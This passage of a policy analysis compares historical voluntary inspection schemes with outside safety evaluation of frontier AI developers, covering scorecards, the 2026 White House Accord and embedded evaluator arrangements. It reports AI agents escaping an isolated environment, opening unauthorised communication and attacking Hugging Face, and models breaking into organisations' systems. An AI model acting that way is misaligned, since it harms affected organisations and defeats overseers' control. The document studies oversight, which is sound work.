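The finding that members improved more slowly was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That is a weak test, because it can detect an effect only in the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Participants may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement, but not to conclude that it made them worse. The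 whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

King and Lenox argue that poor performers joined because they had more to gain from membership. If every member displays the same commitment and nobody checks it, outsiders can't tell a clean company from a dirty one. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this problem adverse selection and lists two others: members may stop trying once they have joined, and firms that stay out still benefit if the industry's reputation improves.

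The study shows that a scheme without sanctions can contain more than its share of poor performers and fail to improve them. It doesn't show that polluters rushed to join. The first participants already belonged to the trade association, and firms that joined later were not noticeably different from them.

Manchester's boiler inspectors seem to have attracted mainly owners who already cared about safety, because they charged a fee, looked for faults, and brought an owner little public credit for a clean report. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which seems to have attracted the opposite kind of member, offered public credit without an inspection. The same difference probably applies to AI. A company with poor safety practices has little to fear from signing a general promise, but good reason to avoid an auditor who can read its internal records.

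The American nuclear industry built a stricter system after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. All of them joined, and experienced staff from other plants help inspect each member's plant. King and Lenox cite a 1994 book in which Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

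The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations may have done better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program because it had fewer members, government regulation had reduced competition among them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a plant that ignored the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

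### How long adoption took

| Practice | Start | Who moved first | How far it spread | What pushed it further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspection, Britain | 1855 | 271 steam users near Manchester | Under 20% of boilers by 1870 | Insurance from 1859 |
| Boiler inspection, Germany | 1866 | 22 businessmen in Baden | About 20 associations within 10 years; 89,000 boilers around 1900 | Ministry's appeal in 1868; Prussian recognition in 1872; monopoly in 1900 |
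| Boiler insurance, United States | 1866 | One insurer | 2,500 boilers by 1869; 13 insurers by about 1916 | Cover for losses; technical rules after 1906 |
| Electrical product testing, United States | 1894 | Fire insurers | No comparable figure | Insurers and local building inspectors |
| Company audits, United States | Before 1900 | Companies with outside investors | Under 30% in 1900; about 80% in 1933 | Investors; stock exchange request in 1932; law in 1934 |
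| Hospital accreditation, United States | 1918 | A surgeons' association | 89 of the first 692 surveyed; over 3,200 by 1950 | Medicare payments from 1965 |
| Nuclear peer review, United States | 1979 | All operators together | Every operator, almost at once | A major accident and a strong regulator |
| ISO 9000 | 1987 | European companies | About 28,000 certificates in early 1993; over 400,000 in 2000 | Customers and governments |
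| Responsible Care, United States | 1989 | Members of a trade association | 130 of about 1,500 firms in 1990; 160 in 1996 | Condition of membership |

The figures measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison of speed. Adoption usually took decades when thousands of owners each decided separately. ISO 9000 spread faster because one large customer could influence many suppliers at once. Nuclear peer review spread fastest, but among only a few dozen operators.

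Groups, rather than single firms, usually moved first. Groups of owners started the boiler associations, and insurers or professional bodies started several of the other schemes. These groups shared the early costs, and the models of waiting suggest that such costs are a large part of what holds a first adopter back.

### Voluntary spread and the threat of law

Financial audits of companies are the best example of a practice that became normal before the law required it. The ISO 9000 quality management standard is nearly as good an example, although some governments encouraged its use. American boiler insurance and testing by Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew mainly because insurers wanted to avoid losses.

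Other schemes were voluntary only in a limited sense. Fairbairn's association hoped to keep government inspectors out, though Bartrip doubts that legislation was as close as manufacturers feared. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies* that chemical companies were devising Responsible Care at about the time Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act, and that the two sets of rules had much in common. The nuclear operators acted just after an accident, and their regulator could close their plants.

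A threat can produce quick promises, but it may fade once they are made, and companies then have less reason to keep them unless someone is checking. In Manchester and in the chemical industry, voluntary schemes relieved some of the pressure on owners without giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous operator. In Prussia, inspection remained legally required while private inspectors gradually took over the work.

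A legal requirement may not be enough by itself either. West Germany made car inspections compulsory every two years in 1951, but many owners ignored the rule. According to Meile der Innovationen, that changed only in 1961, when number plates began to carry a sticker showing the date of the next inspection. The police and everyone else could then see who had missed one.

### Why the surviving cases may mislead

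Failed schemes leave few records, which makes them harder for historians to study. TÜV Nord and TÜV Rheinland publish histories of their own beginnings because they are still in business. Fitch's paper has only two sentences on the American Steam Boiler Insurance Company, Hartford's failed competitor. Bourveau and colleagues' sample similarly leaves out companies that published no annual report or whose reports no library kept, and those companies were probably less likely to have an auditor.

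Suppose 40 industries tried voluntary inspection, 30 of them with insurers' support, and it caught on in six of those 30 and two of the other ten. Insurers' support would have made no difference, since the success rate was 20% either way. But someone who knew only about the eight successes might credit the insurers, because six of the eight had their support.

No one knows how many voluntary inspection schemes failed, so their success rate can't be estimated from the historical record. It is safer to draw conclusions from comparisons within one industry. British and German owners used similar boilers and founded similar associations within eleven years of each other, and inspection became general sooner in the country where the state required it. But this comparison covers only two countries, which differed in many other ways.

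An inspector with a long record can still be wrong. DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained* reports that a Brazilian dam collapsed and killed hundreds of people shortly after an inspection by TÜV Süd, the successor of the Mannheim association. Credit-rating agencies also had long records before the 2008 crisis.

### What frontier AI shares with these cases

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in that it has few companies and one bad accident could damage all their reputations. Like the public companies of the 1920s, frontier AI companies need outside capital. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, so secrecy is not a new obstacle.

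The comparison with nuclear power is weaker because AI developers compete more directly. An American electricity company with a regional monopoly gained few customers when another company's reactor shut down, so it had little competitive reason to keep what it knew about safety to itself. An AI developer may win business when a rival delays a model.

The comparison with company accounts has a different weakness. Investors wanted audits because false accounts could cost them their own money. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall on people who never invested in the developer or bought its products. In that case, investors would demand safety audits only if they expected lawsuits, lost customers or new laws to reduce the developer's value.

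Inspectors and insurers could also learn from frequent boiler explosions. Britain had at least 48 in 1863 alone, most of them small enough for an insurer to survive, and an engineer could examine the broken metal afterwards. The worst AI accidents would be rarer and could affect many countries at once. Koivula and Tlaie think this makes AI much harder to insure than cars, although a few insurers have begun to try. Smaller AI failures are common enough to provide some data, but they may be little help in estimating the risk of sabotage or catastrophic misuse.

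Boilers changed slowly, so an inspector who came once a year would usually find the same machine, a little more worn, and could use much the same tests. A frontier AI developer may replace its main model several times in a year, so a yearly audit would miss most of what it released.

The closest precedent for the promise that six AI developers signed at the White House in September 2026 is probably the Baden ministry's appeal of 1868, because in both cases a government asked for outside inspection without requiring it. The appeal brought in enough members for the Mannheim association to hire one engineer. The associations did not become responsible for every boiler owner in Germany who needed an inspection until a law gave them that responsibility in 1900.

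## What AI companies promised and what they did: counts from 2023 to 2026

Before the White House promise of September 2026, seven AI companies had made the White House an earlier set of promises in July 2023, including one to have independent experts test their most powerful new models. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. By the end of 2024, only half of the 16 had published evidence of organised outside testing. Several groups have since scored AI companies on this and other safety practices. Their counts mostly measure what companies publish, so they give only a rough idea of how far outside testing had spread by mid-2026.

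### The 2023 promises to the White House

The companies made eight commitments, ranging from security to the labelling of AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes-or-no items. The commitment on red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults, became three items: whether a company did this itself, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered every risk the White House had listed, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself.

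A company got a point when its own public documents showed it had done what the item described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every item. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the promises better, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. But six of the first seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and none of the later signatories did. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. The effect of signing early therefore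 can't be separated from the effect of belonging to the Forum, and companies may have done both because of their size and interest in safety.

The item-by-item scores that Wang and colleagues published allow a comparison of outside testing with other practices:

| What the company's documents showed | First seven signatories | Next eight | Apple | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes what its model can do | 7 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
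| Lists uses it forbids | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| Describes its model's limitations | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Has outsiders red-team its model | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Red-teams its model itself | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Publishes safety evaluations | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also advertises the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Amazon and Microsoft scored well overall but got no point for outside red-teaming.

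Oddly, more companies got the point for outside red-teaming than for internal red-teaming. Strict scoring may partly explain this. Adobe described internal red-teaming of its image generator but got no point because it didn't make clear which risks the tests covered. Companies may also be more likely to announce an outside test than a routine internal one.

The promises covered fewer models than they seemed to. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released by then. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under that wording, a company could release a smaller or cheaper model without outside testing. The commitments also didn't specify how much red-teaming was enough.

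The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Some of them might have invited outside testers even if they hadn't signed.

### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and no company got an overall grade above C+.

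Four of the nine companies named the outsiders who had tested their flagship model before its release: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory). Comparison with an earlier edition's evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), shows what had changed in about half a year.

| Company | Outside testers, late 2025 | Outside testers, mid-2026 |
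|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nine named organisations | Five named organisations, plus individual experts |
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
| Google DeepMind | Several, unnamed | Three named organisations |
| Meta | None mentioned | Eight named organisations |
| xAI | Some, unnamed | Not specified |
| Z.ai | A Chinese government academy | None |
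| Alibaba, DeepSeek | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Mistral | Not graded | None mentioned |

Five of eight companies reported some outside testing in late 2025, and four of nine did so in mid-2026. Meta started naming testers, while Z.ai said it had commissioned no tests of its newer model. The change at xAI may be only a change in reporting, because its earlier claim came from a questionnaire that it didn't return in 2026. The two editions also cover different models, and a company may invite fewer testers for a modest update than for a major release.

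OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave any tester was between two and three weeks, which is less than evaluators often need under the AEF-1 standard. Google DeepMind began to name its testers but gave them less time than the three to five weeks it had reported in the earlier edition.

The companies also controlled much of what the public learned. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had the final say over what their own documents reported about the findings. Both offered to pay testers, though some of OpenAI's declined, and both said payment didn't depend on the results. OpenAI's outside tests finished after its staff were already using the model widely, too late to prevent harm from that early use. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the industry.

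The Future of Life Institute also asked whether companies had allowed something closer to an audit, in which outside experts check a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities. This includes checking whether the tests were good enough and whether the results were accurate and correctly interpreted. The institute found no such review for any of the nine flagship models. METR did much of this checking in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, but for earlier models. The finding still suggests that no company had made such a review a regular part of releasing a model, at least before METR's staff began working inside Anthropic that autumn.

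### Whether practices that companies control spread faster

Companies have less control over what an outside audit reveals than over what they write in their own policies. If they mainly want to look responsible while giving up little, published policies should spread before audits.

Safety frameworks, the best-known example of such policies, describe which dangerous capabilities a company will look for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed commitments centred on such frameworks. Seven of the signatories listed by Wang and colleagues are among the nine companies in the 2026 index. Five of those seven had published a framework by June 2026, but Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) had not.

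These are the figures for the nine companies, drawn mainly from the index:

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Signed the 2024 Seoul commitments | 7 |
| Published a safety framework | 5 |
| Published tests of its flagship model's biological or chemical risks | 5 |
| Offered rewards to outsiders who report flaws | 5 |
| Named outside testers for its flagship model | 4 |
| Published a whistleblower policy | 2 |
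| Ran a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm | 0 |
| Had outsiders review its own safety tests | 0 |

The most and least common practices in the table fit the idea that companies prefer to stay in control. Signing a promise was the most common, and no company had opened its own tests to review. But the counts for the two practices in the middle, publishing a framework and naming outside testers, differ by only one company, Elon Musk's xAI. With nine companies in the table, that difference is too small to support a general rule.

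Two other rows don't fit the idea well. A whistleblower policy costs little to publish and leaves the company in charge, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had published one. Trials of whether a model helps people cause harm also leave the company in charge, but they are expensive and slow, and nobody had run one on these models. The White House scores also contain an exception, since more companies used outside red-teamers than published their own safety evaluations. Expense and the risk of embarrassment probably matter as well as control.

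The clearest difference in the table is that four companies let outsiders test a model, but none let them check the company's own testing of its flagship. Companies may be more reluctant to allow the second kind of check because faults in their testing would cast doubt on what they have already told the public, while faults in a model may look like ordinary engineering problems that they can fix before release.

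The spread of frameworks wasn't wholly voluntary by 2026 either. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies published and expanded them as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Law may therefore partly explain why frameworks have spread further than deeper outside checks.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored a broader group of 13 companies on 100 items about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. Most companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators assess a model before its release.

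The five Frontier Model Forum members in the sample all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a very high one. Companies might behave this way if they mainly compared themselves with one another. If so, one well-audited company could raise the level the others consider respectable, but no company would gain much by being first.

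IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the earlier suggestion that business customers will care about audits sooner than the public does. But the three companies are not competing to build the most capable models, so they may also lose less by revealing how they work.

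### Reversals

A company can drop a practice it has adopted. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but much of the fall may come from scoring changes. According to the index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new items and made several others harder to satisfy. They also included Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four scored below the previous year's average.

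Comparing the same companies across years is more informative, though the harder items also affected these results. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five and Google six, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Not every loss came from the scoring. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but it stopped doing so in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

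The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models came close to a danger limit. Anthropic had promised to pause even if no other company did. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised only to consider a pause, depending in part on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the 2025 Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

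There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the careful company loses its position and the public may be no safer. The reviewers who graded the frameworks worried more about the effect on everyone else. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The threshold model shows how this could happen. Suppose five companies follow a strict rule. The first will drop it whatever the others do, the second will drop it once one other company has, the third once two have, and so on. When the first company drops the rule, the other four follow one by one. If the second company had promised unconditionally to keep the rule and had done so, only the first would have dropped it, because the third was waiting for two. An unconditional promise can protect a practice at several companies, and adding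 a clause about rivals removes that protection.

Conditional promises can also help a practice to spread, as in the assurance game described earlier. A condition weakens the commitment of a company that had already made one, but it may persuade an uncommitted company to adopt the practice. In either case, a company has to know what its rivals are doing. If it can't check their safeguards, it may relax its own because of a rumour or a misleading announcement. Independent audits could provide reliable information about those safeguards.

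By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of frontier models, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, these offers depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals didn't define what would start or end a pause. A company might make such an offer because it sincerely wanted to stop together with the others, or because it had no wish to stop and expected that the conditions would never be met.

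Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the weaker pause commitments as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding. Those commitments are weaker evidence about audits, because a company that pauses could lose its place at the frontier, while a limited audit puts far less at risk. A company can also weaken its pause commitments while promising more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's current framework commits it to outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures and to outside reviews of its risk reports. The drop in named testers at OpenAI and Anthropic is more direct evidence of a possible retreat from outside testing, but it is based on a comparison of only two models at each company.

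### What the scorecards miss

Most of the scores depend on public documents. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish information, so a company may have kept the others without leaving any public evidence. The Future of Life Institute also uses a questionnaire, but it has to assume that the companies' answers are true. In the transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those that left researchers to gather the information, so a rise in a company's score may reflect only more effort spent on reporting.

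The results also depend on what the graders count. Four of the 30 White House items concerned ways to identify AI-generated images and audio. Companies that made no image or audio generators often got these points automatically, and the average for this commitment was 92%. Without those four items, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%. A company that got all four points automatically and did nothing else would have scored 13%, the same as Apple.

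The Future of Life Institute's choice of indicators reflects its own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute also let each reviewer decide how much weight to give the indicators within a subject, and it keeps the individual grades confidential. Its overall grade is a poor guide to how much access a company gives outside testers. Anthropic got the highest grade but named only one outside tester for its flagship model, while second-place OpenAI named five.

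A yes-or-no item can also hide how limited a practice is. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Even so, all four later got a point for including AI systems in their bounty programmes. By 2026, OpenAI was offering $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that defeated all of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards in a set test. A simple count would record no change at OpenAI between the end of 2024 and 2026, although the newer programme went much further.

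Counts of outside testers have the same weakness. A tester who spends four days querying a finished product counts the same as one who spends three weeks with the safeguards switched off, and a tester with close ties to the developer counts the same as an independent one. One of the eight organisations Meta named in 2026 was Scale AI, and Wan and colleagues mention Meta's major acquisition of that company in 2025. Meta didn't say whether any of its testers depended on it financially.

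## How outside evaluation of AI companies widened in 2026: a case history

The scorecards end in June 2026, just before the busiest months so far for AI audits. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. By mid-November, Anthropic had given six outside evaluators desks and nearly the same access as an employee, OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluation groups, and six companies had promised the White House that outsiders would check their safety controls.

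### From the July attack to the second week of September

The agents escaped from an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and kept up the attack for several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Hundreds eventually joined in. OpenAI said the models had used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). The company called it the most severe activity of this kind it had identified by then.

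OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from the non-profit METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research. They had two days on site at first and six in total, after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Even the limited AAL-1 audit usually takes weeks or months.

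In late July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It soon had 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world came to need them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or mention audits. But they described the waiting problem from the inside, writing that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

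By 30 July, President Trump had floated further controls on AI, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it said publicly that it was working with METR and others on outside reviews, American Banker reported. Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Amodei on 10 August with questions about those incidents. On 2 September he wrote again to say that the company's reply was insufficient and that it had not released the logs he had requested. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence that month, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*.

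The pressure peaked in the second week of September. Anthropic reported a fourth break-in on 9 September, and two days later researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked a software repository in May, before the Hugging Face incident. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them of gambling with people's lives. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, announced he was joining METR and called for independent assessments of whether companies met minimum safety standards.

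### The pledges of 12 September

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Most of his proposals depended on other companies and on governments, including China's, but Anthropic could act alone on the one about outside evaluators. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Anthropic would let the evaluators work on its premises, with company laptops and much the same permissions as its own risk assessment staff. They would check the company's safety practices and report incidents.

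OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to adopt the suggestion of "independent evaluators with employee-like access". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay without promising to give outside evaluators access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed working through.

Anthropic's promise on evaluators was unconditional, but its position on slowing down still depended largely on what others did. This difference fits the risks, since a company has far more to lose by slowing down alone than by being audited. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had more reason than usual to look trustworthy.

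### The White House Accord of 29 September

Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

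1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from getting into other people's systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
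4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above, including the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

A company could arguably satisfy the third layer with either an evaluation or an audit, and an evaluation can be far narrower. The four layers also don't specify how long the outsider stays, what the outsider may see or whether the public learns the result. The fourth layer is more demanding than it looks, because it puts an auditor's findings before people with authority over the chief executive. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution when someone was likely to act on a bad result, and a board committee could act on one too if its members were willing.

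The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, but for now it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more as a final step, writing that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

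### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic and its evaluators still had to agree on who would control publication. In the second week of October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about limits on access and redactions (passages the company removes before publication).

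Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It cannot veto what METR's six embedded evaluators conclude about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, which, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the two sides fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

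Anthropic doesn't share its model architecture with METR's embedded evaluators because they may also work for other developers, though it says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter. METR also keeps the team's work hidden from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions partly address developers' fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals.

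Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has set up three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators conduct a narrow investigation and need the company's approval to publish.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- In the third, which only METR had reached by mid-October, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

SecureBio was in the first tier and reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A new evaluator can therefore work its way up, which may help with the track-record problem, but the company it is supposed to judge decides whether it advances.

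Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised another difference in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that big banks get teams of resident examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and suggested judging Anthropic by whether it adds more as its models improve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security company, was much more enthusiastic and hoped the practice would become standard.

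### METR's November report on the pace of research

On 5 November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff had worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

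METR had unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also in thezvi, reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used in training, internal forecasts and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide information. METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The company could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the missing material.

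Readers therefore have to take more on trust than METR would like. An evaluator with a weaker track record might have persuaded few people on these terms. But the exercise produced a finding that outsiders could not have reached themselves. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was planning to list its shares that month, and it let the criticism stand.

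Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. In his full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators and that Anthropic had started it with METR earlier in the year. The November report therefore did not result from Amodei's September pledge, and Anthropic's redaction rights over it were much wider than those it later accepted for the embedded team.

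### OpenAI's dismissals and its four agreements

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety between Altman's pledge and the company's first agreements. According to thezvi's paraphrase, OpenAI said they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had been closely involved with the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the inquiry's investigators.

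The former employees have mostly discussed the negotiations they saw. Mikita Balesni described watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. According to Balesni, nobody had a good answer. These accounts don't settle whether the dismissals were justified, since the two sides are mostly talking about different things. Either way, staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outsiders may be more guarded with the next evaluator.

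On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo's assignment is described in the most detail. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within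 that run. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. This comes close to an outside review of a company's testing, which the Future of Life Institute could not find for any flagship model in June. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These are the main terms of the engagements from July to November:

| Engagement | Access | Duration | Payment | Redaction and publication |
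|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack | On-site investigation of the agents' behaviour | Six days on site | METR takes no fee | Investigators published their findings; redaction terms not reported |
| METR at Anthropic, on the pace of research | Sensitive internal data and about 15 interviews | 12 August to 29 October | No fee; METR gets model access and usage credits | Anthropic could remove any non-public information; METR could say what was missing |
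| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly that of internal risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Announced 15 October; no end date reported | METR takes no fee | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Not reported | Not reported | Needs approval to publish |
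| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records; approved staff | Four months | Not reported | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from one training run | Not reported | METR takes no fee | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents; approved researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
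| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not reported | Not reported | Will publish what it learns; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. Mowshowitz thought its assignment looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it doesn't make the assignment an audit.

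### How far delivery matched the promise

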